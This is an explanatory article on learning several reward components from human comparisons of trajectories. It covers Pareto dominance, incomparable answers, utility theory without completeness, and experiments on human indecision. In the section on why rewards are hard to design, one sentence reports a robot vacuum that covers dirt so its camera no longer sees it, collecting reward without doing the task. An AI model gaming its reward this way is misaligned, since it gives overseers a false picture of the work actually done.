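# Learning reward vectors from trajectory comparisons when objectives conflict

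## Comparing trajectories that serve several goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and the surroundings change in response. For a self-driving car, the state might include its own position and speed and the nearby traffic, and an action might be braking. The record of states and actions from one complete run is called a trajectory. The agent picks actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in every state. Both the agent's choices and the changes in its surroundings involve chance, so one policy can produce many different trajectories.

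A designer normally defines good behaviour with a reward, which assigns a number to every step. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers, and training looks for the policy with the highest average total reward. The same scheme applies to language models, where the user's request is the starting state and each response is a trajectory.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person (the labeller) says which of two trajectories is better, and an algorithm infers a reward from these answers, so a designer doesn't have to specify one. The usual algorithms assign each trajectory a single number, which works when the labeller can always rank two trajectories or call them equal. It works less well when the labeller compares a fast, risky car trip with a slow, careful one and finds neither better because they serve different goals. A recent line of research uses such answers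 to learn a separate reward for each goal.

### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

Driving shows the difficulty. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of two imaginary trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

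The remaining two failed a finer test, which measures how high the risk of a crash can be before a reward function ranks driving below staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, a parked car 0 and a crash −10. A policy that completes the trip with probability p then earns 100p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is zero at p = 1/11. With these made-up numbers, driving beats staying parked even for a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation with the published rewards and converted the results into kilometres per collision. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would beat staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply.

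Part of the difficulty is the number of objectives. A reward for driving has to combine progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone else into one number, and nobody knows the right weights in advance. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

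*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four main reasons why rewards are hard to design. One is that the trade-off between objectives is unknown. The others are that agents can collect reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it; that rewards can mix the goal with hints on how to reach it; and that some outcomes, such as a patient's death, seem to call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle.

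Labellers can compare trajectories without assigning numbers. People find it hard to score trajectories consistently, but judging one better than another is, as Knox and colleagues put it, "sometimes easy". Ranking a parked car above a crash is easy. It is harder to rank a quick trip with two close calls against a slow trip with none, because the labeller has to weigh speed against safety, a tradeoff the designer could not write down. The algorithm receives only which trajectory the labeller preferred.

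### Fitting a reward and training on it

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It fits a reward function to the labeller's comparisons, then trains a policy on that function with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiments, the labeller watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and a neural network learned to assign a reward to every step.

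The two steps ran at the same time, and the labeller kept receiving new clips from the improving policy. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the fitted reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly.

The researchers used the method to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function. They needed only 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour. They also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores.

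The first step needs an assumption about how a labeller's answers depend on the reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Write U(τ) for the total reward, or utility, of a trajectory τ when it is a single number. The probability that the labeller prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is then

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

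The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two utilities are equal, the gap is 0 and the probability is 0.5. A gap of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.88, so the labeller picks the better trajectory about 88 times in 100. A gap of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

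Fitting the reward means finding the function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a candidate function puts τ₁ ahead of τ₂ by 2 units of utility, which gives τ₁ a 0.881 probability of being chosen. If the labeller chose τ₁, that comparison adds −ln(0.881) = 0.13 to the candidate's penalty; if the labeller chose τ₂, it adds −ln(0.119) = 2.13. The algorithm adjusts the function to minimize the sum of these penalties over all comparisons. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every utility changes none of them, and the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale.

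The model is an idealisation. People make some mistakes however large the gap is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was a coin toss. This lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84.

People may not compare trajectories by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward, yet most people would probably prefer the second. The researchers proposed that people respond to regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best available actions. When they collected comparisons from people in a small simulated world, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. The distinction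 matters most for short clips. If two trajectories begin in the same state and run to the end, and chance plays no part in how the surroundings respond, the two models give identical probabilities. Whole car trips between the same two places nearly meet these conditions.

### Keeping the objectives apart

Now let driving have two objectives, speed and safety, and give each trip a total reward on each. The pair of totals is the trip's utility vector, written u. With d objectives the vector has d components, each of them a sum of per-step rewards just as before. Consider four trips over the same route, with higher scores better on both counts and speed listed first:

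- A = (6, 2), fast, with some risk
- B = (2, 6), slow and careful
- C = (5, 1), a little slower than A and a little more dangerous
- D = (2, 1), as slow as B and as dangerous as C

We compare two trips by subtracting the second trip's utility vector from the first's, which gives the difference vector δ. For A and C, δ = (6 − 5, 2 − 1) = (1, 1), so A is one point better on each objective. For A and B, δ = (4, −4), so A is four points better on speed and four points worse on safety.

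One trajectory Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The first trajectory therefore dominates when no component of δ is negative and at least one is positive. Only the signs of the components matter, so nobody has to decide how many points of safety a point of speed is worth.

| Pair (first, second) | Difference vector δ | Relation |
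|---|---|---|
| A, B | (4, −4) | incomparable |
| A, C | (1, 1) | A dominates C |
| A, D | (4, 1) | A dominates D |
| B, C | (−3, 5) | incomparable |
| B, D | (0, 5) | B dominates D |
| C, D | (3, 0) | C dominates D |

The last two rows show why the definition allows ties. B and D are equally slow, but B is much safer, so no sensible passenger would choose D.

A labeller who judged strictly by dominance would therefore need four answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. The last two answers both name no winner, but for different reasons. "Equal" is right when δ is (0, 0), meaning the trips match on everything that matters to the labeller, for instance when the car repeats trip A the next day with the same scores. "Incomparable" is right when δ has both positive and negative components, as with A and B, where one trip is much faster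 and the other much safer.

These scores represent the labeller's judgements, which the learning algorithm cannot see and must infer from the answers. The labeller need not think of them as numbers. In the master's thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* (December 2025), Bianconi assumes that the labeller rates each trajectory on every objective, takes the difference, and gives one of the four answers with probabilities that depend on that difference. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the answers are probabilistic because people waver and make mistakes, especially when the differences are small. Also like the Bradley-Terry model, this scheme is a modelling choice, and Bianconi concedes that a real person may follow a quite different procedure.

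People can also fail to compare two trajectories for reasons unrelated to conflicting goals. Bianconi's example is two chess games that start from different positions, one much harder to play than the other. A labeller may also be unsure. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) sets such cases aside and takes "incomparable" to mean that the objectives conflict. This assumption matters because if labellers often answered "incomparable" out of confusion or fatigue, an algorithm that treated every such answer as a sign of conflict would infer conflicts that don't exist.

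The same situation comes up with language models. Of two responses to a question, one may be more complete and the other briefer. Bianconi notes that the people who compare responses for training can usually only choose one response over the other.

Dominance also applies to policies. A policy's utility vector is the average of the utility vectors of the trajectories it produces, and the Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose there are four policies, each of which always produces a different one of the four trips. A dominates C and D, and nothing dominates A or B, so A and B form the front. Someone in a hurry would pick A and someone with a small child would pick B, but nobody who cares only about speed and safety has a reason to pick C or D. An algorithm that learned the utility vectors could offer both A and B and let the user choose.

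### Where the question came from

Learning reward vectors from trajectory comparisons combines ideas from two fields. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains policies on a reward with several components, but a designer has to supply those components. Preference-based reinforcement learning learns the reward from preferences instead, but almost always as a single number.

Wirth and colleagues noted in 2017 that a single utility number that reproduces every comparison is sure to exist only if the labeller can compare every pair. None of the utility-learning methods they surveyed could turn incomparable pairs into a set of Pareto-optimal policies. In a list of open problems, they briefly suggested learning a "non-scalar utility function", whose values can differ in several dimensions, and passing it to multi-objective reinforcement learning. The common practice was to discard incomparable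 pairs. Christiano and colleagues, for example, let labellers mark a pair as impossible to compare and then left it out of the data.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) described incomparable pairs as common in human judgements and "surprisingly overlooked". They showed that finding the utility vector with the fewest components that reproduces a given set of comparisons is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also conjectured that it is computationally hard to decide whether a policy is Pareto-optimal given only the labeller's ordering of the trajectories, without numerical scores.

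Bianconi's thesis took this conjecture as a reason to learn numerical rewards instead. Doing so introduces some bias, because numerical rewards imply how much better one trajectory is than another, which the labeller never said. Bianconi knew of no work that had followed up the survey's suggestion, although others had already learned reward vectors from comparisons. The earlier method that the thesis discusses needs a labeller who can judge each pair under a stated weighting of the objectives. Bianconi's labeller only has to give one of the four answers, and the thesis proposes three candidate models of how people choose among them. In July 2026, Drago and colleagues, including Bianconi, proposed a single model and worked out how much of the utility vector such answers can reveal.

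## How Pareto dominance sorts pairs of trajectories

As the four car trips showed, the signs in the difference vector δ determine how a labeller who judges strictly by dominance answers. Checking whether each trajectory is at least as good as the other on every objective gives the same answers.

| Components of δ | First at least as good throughout? | Second at least as good throughout? | Answer |
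|---|---|---|---|
| none negative, at least one positive | yes | no | first is better |
| none positive, at least one negative | no | yes | second is better |
| all zero | yes | yes | equal |
| some positive, some negative | no | no | incomparable |

Every difference vector falls into exactly one row. Dominance also never forms a cycle. If one trajectory dominates a second and the second dominates a third, then the first dominates the third, because adding two difference vectors with no negative components cannot produce a negative component.

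However, Pareto dominance ignores the size of the differences. If one trip scores ten points higher than another on speed and a hundredth of a point lower on safety, the two are incomparable, even though most passengers would take the faster trip. The result is the same when each trip is four points better on one of the two objectives.

Looser rules can handle such cases. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives a simplified version of ELECTRE III, a multi-criteria decision method. In its example, one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls short by two points or more on the remaining one. Under this rule (1, 1, 1) beats (0, 0, 2), although neither dominates the other. However, rules of this kind can produce cycles. Among three options scoring (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0)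 and (0, 1, 2), the first does better than the second on two criteria, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. The two-point veto blocks this cycle, but a three-point veto would not. Dominance never produces cycles, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

### How often one trajectory dominates another

How many pairs remain unranked depends mainly on the number of objectives. Suppose that each component of δ is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, and that exact ties never happen. All d components are then positive with probability (1/2)^d, and all negative with the same probability. The chance that one trajectory dominates the other is therefore

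2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

This does not depend on the sizes of the differences. Showing the two trajectories in random order makes each component symmetric around zero, so the important assumption is that the components are independent.

Real objectives are often positively correlated. A skilful driver may be both faster and safer than a clumsy one, in which case the components of δ tend to share a sign. The chance of dominance can be calculated exactly in one simple case. Suppose component i is s + eᵢ, where s is shared by all objectives (say, the difference in driving skill) and eᵢ is specific to one. If s and the eᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, symmetric about zero, any two components have a correlation of 0.5. All components are positive exactly when −s is smaller than every eᵢ. Since −s has the same distribution as each eᵢ, it is the smallest of these d + 1 numbers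 with probability 1/(d + 1). It is the largest, making every component negative, with the same probability. The chance of dominance is therefore 2/(d + 1).

| Objectives | Dominance, independent components | Dominance, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Dominance is less common when objectives conflict. For two normally distributed components with correlation ρ, the chance that one trajectory dominates the other is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 86% at ρ = 0.9, 33% at ρ = −0.5 and 14% at ρ = −0.9.

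With many objectives, even a weak negative correlation between them can prevent any trajectory from dominating another. If every two of the d components have the same correlation, it cannot fall below −1/(d − 1), since the variance of their sum (after rescaling them to equal variance) would otherwise be negative. At that limit the rescaled components always sum to zero, so a gain in one comes with a loss in another and no trajectory dominates another. The limit is −1 for two objectives but only −0.11 for ten.

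Pairs that the labeller cannot rank are commonly thrown away. With ten independent objectives and a labeller who judges strictly by dominance, collecting 1,000 clear preferences would then take about 512,000 comparisons. The share of clear preferences may also shrink during training. An untrained agent produces many trajectories that do badly on every objective, and these are easy to rank below others. Once the agent produces only trajectories that no other trajectory dominates, every pair is either equal or incomparable.

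### Utility theory without completeness

Standard utility theory excludes the fourth row of the first table by assumption. Its completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) opens with a passage from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. In it, they granted that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither rank two options nor call them equally desirable.

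In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the utility axioms. People violate the other axioms too, but those at least describe how a reasonable person would want to choose, whereas Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a mistake that reflection might correct, but it is much less clear that someone who cannot rank a fast trip against a safe one has made any mistake.

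One objection to leaving pairs unranked is that a series of acceptable swaps can end in a loss. Suppose a passenger has a ticket for A, where the trips are A = (6, 2), B = (2, 6) and C = (5, 1) from the previous section. The passenger has no objection to swapping A for B, since the two are incomparable, and then no objection to swapping B for C for the same reason. But C is worse than A on both objectives. A complete ranking would prevent this, but so would refusing any option dominated by one given up earlier. Incomplete preferences therefore make it necessary to remember past choices, but they do not force anyone into a loss.

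Without completeness, one utility function is no longer enough, but a set of them can do the job. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, showed that a vector-valued utility can represent incomplete preferences, provided they are in a certain sense "not too incomplete". Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, treated lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A policy is a lottery over trajectories in this sense. If a person's preferences satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, and the set of outcomes meets a technical condition, then there is a set of utility functions 𝒰 such that

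p is at least as good as q exactly when E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in 𝒰.

Here E[u(p)] is the average utility of lottery p. When the functions in 𝒰 disagree about which lottery is better, the person cannot compare the two. If 𝒰 contains a single function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If it contains d functions, one per objective, the formula tests whether one option is at least as good as the other on every objective, as in the first table.

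Several details of this theory carry over to learning rewards. Dubra and colleagues proved that the set 𝒰 is unique only in a particular sense, since different sets can give the same comparisons. Adding a third utility equal to speed plus safety would change no comparison, because a trip at least as good on both speed and safety is also at least as good on their sum. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, pointed out that some functions in the set typically give two options equal values even when one is strictly preferred. For example, the slow, safe trip B is clearly better than the slow, dangerous trip D, but the two tie on speed.

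The set of utilities can also be infinite. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that preferences need to meet only surprisingly weak conditions to have such a representation, unless the set has to be finite. Aumann had a related problem with a theorem in the 1962 paper, which was false as stated. Aumann (1964) corrected it by showing that the theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. A model with d objectives already assumes a finite set.

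### Telling indifference from indecision

A labeller with four possible answers can say whether two trajectories are equal or incomparable. Economists usually see only what people choose, and a person who sometimes picks A and sometimes B might be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Eliaz and Ok (2006) argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices can still reveal which is true.

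We can add a slightly better version of trip A, A⁺ = (6.5, 2.5). A passenger who regards A and B as equally good must prefer A⁺ to B, since A⁺ is better than something just as good as B. A passenger who finds A and B incomparable may still be unable to rank A⁺ against B. If we offer all three trips, the indifferent passenger will always take A⁺, while the undecided passenger might take A⁺ or B, but never A.

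The undecided passenger breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If A and B are both acceptable when offered together, the axiom requires that whenever B is acceptable from a larger set containing A, A is acceptable too. Eliaz and Ok relaxed the axiom to allow this and built a theory of choice on the weaker version.

An algorithm should not record "incomparable" as "equal". Suppose trip A is incomparable with B, and B is incomparable with C. If both pairs were recorded as equal, A and C would have to be equal too, but A dominates C.

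### How many objectives the answers require

Suppose an analyst has a complete, error-free record of which trajectories dominate which, but does not know the objectives behind it. The smallest number of objectives that can reproduce the record is its order dimension, a concept Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. The order dimension for the four trips A to D is two. One objective is not enough because it would rank A against B or make them equal, but speed and safety together reproduce all six relations.

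Six trips are enough to require three objectives. Let the scores measure speed, safety and comfort, in that order:

| Trip | Scores | Trips that dominate it |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | (1, 0, 0) | Q₂, Q₃ |
| P₂ | (0, 1, 0) | Q₁, Q₃ |
| P₃ | (0, 0, 1) | Q₁, Q₂ |
| Q₁ | (0, 1, 1) | none |
| Q₂ | (1, 0, 1) | none |
| Q₃ | (1, 1, 0) | none |

Each P is good at one thing, and the Q with the same number is good at everything else, so the two are incomparable. Now try to reproduce the last column with only two objectives, choosing any scores at all. P₁ must beat Q₁ on at least one of the two objectives, or Q₁ would be at least as good throughout. For the same reason, P₂ must beat Q₂ somewhere, and P₃ must beat Q₃ somewhere. That makes three wins on two objectives, so at least two wins fall on the same objective. Say they are P₁ over Q₁ and P₂ over Q₂. But Q₁ dominates P₂ and Q₂ dominates P₁, so on this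 objective

P₁ > Q₁ ≥ P₂ > Q₂ ≥ P₁.

P₁ would have to score higher than itself. Any other two wins lead to the same contradiction, so the six trips need three objectives. The argument works for any number of pairs built this way, and 20 trajectories can therefore require as many as ten objectives.

Order dimension is only a lower bound on the number of the labeller's objectives. For example, a labeller with three objectives who compares only trips A to D may give answers that two objectives could fully explain.

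Order dimension is also hard to compute. In the example, the analyst has to assign each win of a P over its Q to an objective, and some wins cannot share one. This resembles colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. With two colours the task is easy, because the first choice forces the colours of the neighbours, and so on across the map. With three colours each step leaves a choice open, and nobody knows a method that avoids a very long search in every case. Likewise, there are fast methods for checking whether two objectives suffice, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that checking whether three suffice is NP-complete. Drago, Mussi and Metelli established in 2025 that finding a smallest utility vector is hard, and they trace this hardness to Yannakakis's result.

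The problem is hard in the worst case, but a computer can handle small sets of trajectories. Labellers also make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can change the order dimension or create a cycle that no utility vector can reproduce.

Drago and colleagues therefore assume that d is known. They regard this as a mild requirement because the designer only needs to know which criteria matter, such as speed and safety, and tell the labeller about them, not know how to weight them. They mention that one could instead estimate d by fitting models with different numbers of objectives and checking which best predicts held-out comparisons. This would find a number that predicts well, but not necessarily the smallest possible one.

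### Whether people answer this way

Dominance predicts that people will fail to rank any pair of options that involves a trade-off. Psychologists and economists have tested weaker versions of this prediction, mostly by letting people avoid choosing.

In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) proposed that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. In one problem, participants could rent an apartment or wait to learn about others, and more of them chose to wait when they were offered two apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus than when they were offered only one. If people gave each apartment a value and compared the best one with waiting, adding an apartment could never make waiting more attractive. As the dominance rule would predict, participants also deferred more when neither option dominated than when one was clearly superior.

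Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, offered a different explanation. In the first of seven studies, 190 students made imaginary purchases, such as answering machines and laptops, and could decline to choose. Some saw one attractive product. Others also saw a second product that was either clearly inferior or about equally attractive. The equally attractive products differed from the first on either two or four features. Adding an equally attractive product raised the percentage who declined to choose by 12 percent. Doubling the number of differing features had no significant effect.

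Dhar concluded that people hesitate when options are close in overall attractiveness, and that the difficulty of the trade-offs matters little. The result for two and four features does not contradict the dominance rule, under which one conflict has the same effect as three. The rule is harder to reconcile with a later result in the same series, where the closeness of the options had significantly less effect on deferral after subjects practised making trade-offs in money. Practice does not change which product has which features, so a fixed dominance relation cannot explain this. More likely, the subjects had worked out roughly what each feature was worth to them, which let them rank products that they could not rank before.

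The evidence from these experiments is also weaker than it looked in the 1990s. Researchers have since reanalysed the published data and run 40 replications of such experiments, with 26,703 participants in total. The results cast doubt on whether conflict between options reliably leads people to defer.

Experiments with real stakes show more clearly how common indecision is. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed people 26 menus of two to five headsets, chosen to have similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could decline to choose for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Each participant had a one-in-four chance of winning a headset, and only winners paid any fees.

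About 35% of the people who were free to decline did so at least once, and the whole group declined about one menu in six. The 54 people who declined at least once behaved roughly as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts. In the model tested, a person chooses an option only if it beats all the others on the menu. This model fitted 81% of the 54 better than ordinary utility maximisation did, and 30% perfectly.

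People who could decline to choose also contradicted themselves less. Among them, 71% never reversed a choice between two headsets from one menu to another, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, which narrowed the gap to 61% versus 57%.

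Nielsen and Rigotti used gambles in an online study with over 1,300 subjects. A typical gamble paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. Subjects could prefer one gamble, call the two equal or say that they did not know. Skipping a question did not directly reduce a subject's pay. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the questions answered, used those estimates to predict a new choice, and paid the person based on that prediction. In the main sample, 39% of subjects were unable to rank at least one pair, but such pairs made up only about 3% of all comparisons.

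People do have incomplete preferences, but they rank far more pairs than strict dominance allows. The headsets differed in ways that required trade-offs, yet about two-thirds of the people who could decline to choose never did. The small fee may have discouraged some of them from declining, but the gambles had no fee and produced even less indecision. Money is an easy case, since the likelihood of a verb gives a natural rate of exchange between the two payoffs, and comparing speed with safety may be harder. But a labeller who called half of all pairs incomparable, as dominance with two independent objectives implies, would be far more hesitant than most people in these experiments.

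The evidence for distinguishing "equal" from "incomparable" is stronger. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects could select several options from a menu, which let them express indifference, and some could also avoid choosing. Models with incomplete preferences best described 22% of subjects, who typically showed both indifference and indecision. Nielsen and Rigotti likewise found that their subjects used the two answers differently and took longest to respond when they could not rank the gambles.

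### Conflict or missing information

A person who cannot choose may simply lack information. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or thought might resolve, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Only assertive incompleteness fits the assumption that "incomparable" means conflicting objectives.

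A labeller's answers alone cannot show whether two trajectories are incomparable because objectives conflict or because the labeller is unsure of the facts. Truman Bewley developed a theory in which a person has one utility function but several probability distributions over the facts, and prefers p to q only if p has the higher expected utility under all of them. This rule has the same form as requiring several utilities to agree. Suppose a labeller cares only about safety and does not know whether the road was icy. Trip A was safer if the road was dry and trip B was safer if it was icy, so the labeller calls them incomparable, but could rank them if told the road's condition. An algorithm fitting two objectives could reproduce this answer perfectly, but the objectives it learned would be safety on a dry road and safety on an icy one.

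Nielsen and Rigotti tested this explanation for their gambles. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% were unable to rank some pair, compared with 36% of those who were certain. When the researchers stated the probability outright in another version, the same percentage of subjects reported being unable to rank some pair. Uncertainty about the facts therefore explained little of the indecision. Most of it came from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take. This supports the idea of conflicting values, though an unclear attitude to risk is not quite the same as a clash between two known objectives.

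The headset experiments provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. People who deferred could try the headsets before their final choice in the first experiment, but learned nothing new in the second. If people had deferred mainly to get information, they should have done so more often in the first experiment, but the rates did not differ significantly. However, deferring had a smaller downside in the second experiment, which could have hidden an effect of information.

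Other findings suggest that confusion and difficulty do play a part. In the first headset experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu contained only one headset and they had nothing to trade off. The researchers excluded them because their other deferrals were hard to interpret. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of subjects unable to rank at least one pair rose from 39% to 76%. Longer trajectories or hard-to-read responses could have a similar effect on labellers.

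People can answer confidently without having a settled preference. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment on cleaning up a polluted beach, in which one programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and another partially for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people were asked to state a figure that would make two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied the same preference. Pollution apparently counted for more when people chose than when they set a figure. They can rank the programmes when asked, but their weights on money and pollution depend on the question.

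Inattention alone cannot explain the pattern either. Nielsen and Rigotti also had their subjects answer the same comparisons without the option to skip, and found that 95% reversed at least one clear preference. These reversals were concentrated on the questions that other subjects most often said they could not answer, whereas careless subjects would produce reversals on any question. Some pairs are hard for many people, so an "incomparable" answer carries information about the pair as well as about the labeller's state of mind.

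## What is lost when one number is fitted to the comparisons

Standard reward learning gives each trajectory one number, so any two trajectories are either tied or ranked. This leaves no way to represent the answer "incomparable". Developers therefore discard the pair, count it as half a preference in each direction, or leave out that option and make the labeller choose.

The four car trips, A = (6, 2), B = (2, 6), C = (5, 1) and D = (2, 1), show what a model learns in each case. Under strict dominance, B is incomparable with both A and C, and each of the other four pairs has a winner.

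### Discarding the pair

Drago and colleagues say incomparable pairs are commonly discarded because a labeller who cannot choose is seen as irrational, and the answer therefore as worthless. For the four trips, discarding these pairs leaves four clear preferences. They rank A above C and C above D, but show only that B is above D. B could therefore come first, second or third, and all three rankings fit the remaining answers perfectly.

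A model that gives every trip a number still has to score B, which means trading speed against safety. Suppose the number is a weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. B then scores 2w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 4w, and C scores 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w, so B beats C exactly when w is below 5/8. The labeller gave no opinion on this, and the four clear preferences don't determine it, because every w between 0 and 1 reproduces them all.

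The weight then depends on the algorithm and on which trips happened to be recorded. Suppose the algorithm finds the weights with the lowest sum of squares that put every clear winner at least one point ahead. With all four trips in the dataset, it gives speed and safety a weight of 1/2 each, and B beats C. If nobody had recorded trip A, the labeller's views would be the same, but the algorithm would give 1/3 to speed and 1/5 to safety. Speed would then have 5/8 of the total weight, and B and C would tie.

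The fitted model can also predict a strong preference where the labeller reported none. If it uses the plain sum of the two scores, B gets 8 and C gets 6, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the labeller will choose B with probability 0.88. It predicts the same probability when one trip is a point better than another on both speed and safety, although the labeller has a clear preference in that case and called B and C incomparable.

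### Counting half a preference each way

Christiano and colleagues split the preference evenly when a labeller rated two clips equally good, and Bianconi calls this the most popular way to handle ties. If labellers can only choose a clip or declare a tie, they are likely to declare ties for incomparable pairs too.

No scalar utility U can treat incomparable trips as exactly equal, because A and C would then both equal B, although A dominates C. Allowing some tolerance solves this example but not the general problem. Suppose the labeller states a preference only when two utilities differ by more than a threshold t, an idea that Rao and Kupper used in a 1967 model of ties. With t = 1, utilities of 1.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three answers. Now add a trip E = (1, 5), which B dominates and which is incomparable with A. The two clear preferences, A over C and B over E, require

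U(A) > U(C) + t and U(B) > U(E) + t,

so U(A) + U(B) is more than U(C) + U(E) + 2t. The incomparable pairs, A with E and B with C, require

U(A) ≤ U(E) + t and U(B) ≤ U(C) + t,

so the same sum is at most U(C) + U(E) + 2t. No utilities and no threshold can satisfy both.

An algorithm that fits a Bradley-Terry model to such data still returns an answer. Suppose the data contain the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C equally often, with the first two split evenly and A always chosen over C. The best fit gives B a score halfway between those of A and C. The fitted probability is 0.68 that A beats B, 0.68 that B beats C, and 0.82 that A beats C. The fit therefore shows a mild preference in each of the two evenly split pairs and understates the preference for A over C.

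*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that utilities fitted this way rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a small penalty on large utilities, and a model that can give each option any number.

When incomparable pairs count as half a win for each side, each trajectory's score amounts to the number of trajectories it dominates minus the number that dominate it. A scores 2, B scores 1, C scores 0 and D scores −3, so A ranks above B. Adding two slow, safe trips, (1, 5) and (1, 4), reverses that order. B dominates both and A dominates neither, so B now leads 3 to 2. Whether the model ranks A above B therefore depends on which other trips are in the dataset.

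### Forcing a choice

When labellers have no preference but must choose, the rewards a scalar model fits depend on how they choose. If they pick at random, the result is the same as counting half a preference each way. If they still pick B over A 70 times in 100, the model scores B higher than A by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Labellers who mildly prefer B would produce the same data.

Forced choices can also reveal information about a labeller's weights that the other two treatments miss. If a labeller uses a weighted sum and consistently chooses B over A, they must give speed a weight below 1/2. Someone who knows their own weights but dislikes stating them will reveal them through these choices. But someone who always picks the safer trip just to finish the task will answer just as consistently, and the model will fit this habit as if it were a firm view about safety.

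Drago and colleagues suggest that forced answers may also be less consistent. They cite the headset experiments, although the difference there was small after correction. A bigger problem is that the data do not show which choices the labeller would have declined to make.

### A stable fit

In a thesis, Bianconi fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from a labeller with several objectives. The labeller was a computer program, as in all the experiments by Bianconi and by Drago and colleagues. The agent moved around a 5×5 grid with up to three objectives: reaching a target cell, staying near the top row and keeping away from obstacles. Random movement produced 300 trajectories, and the labeller judged all 44,850 possible pairs. Bianconi dropped the incomparable pairs, split the ties evenly and fitted the model ten times from different starting values.

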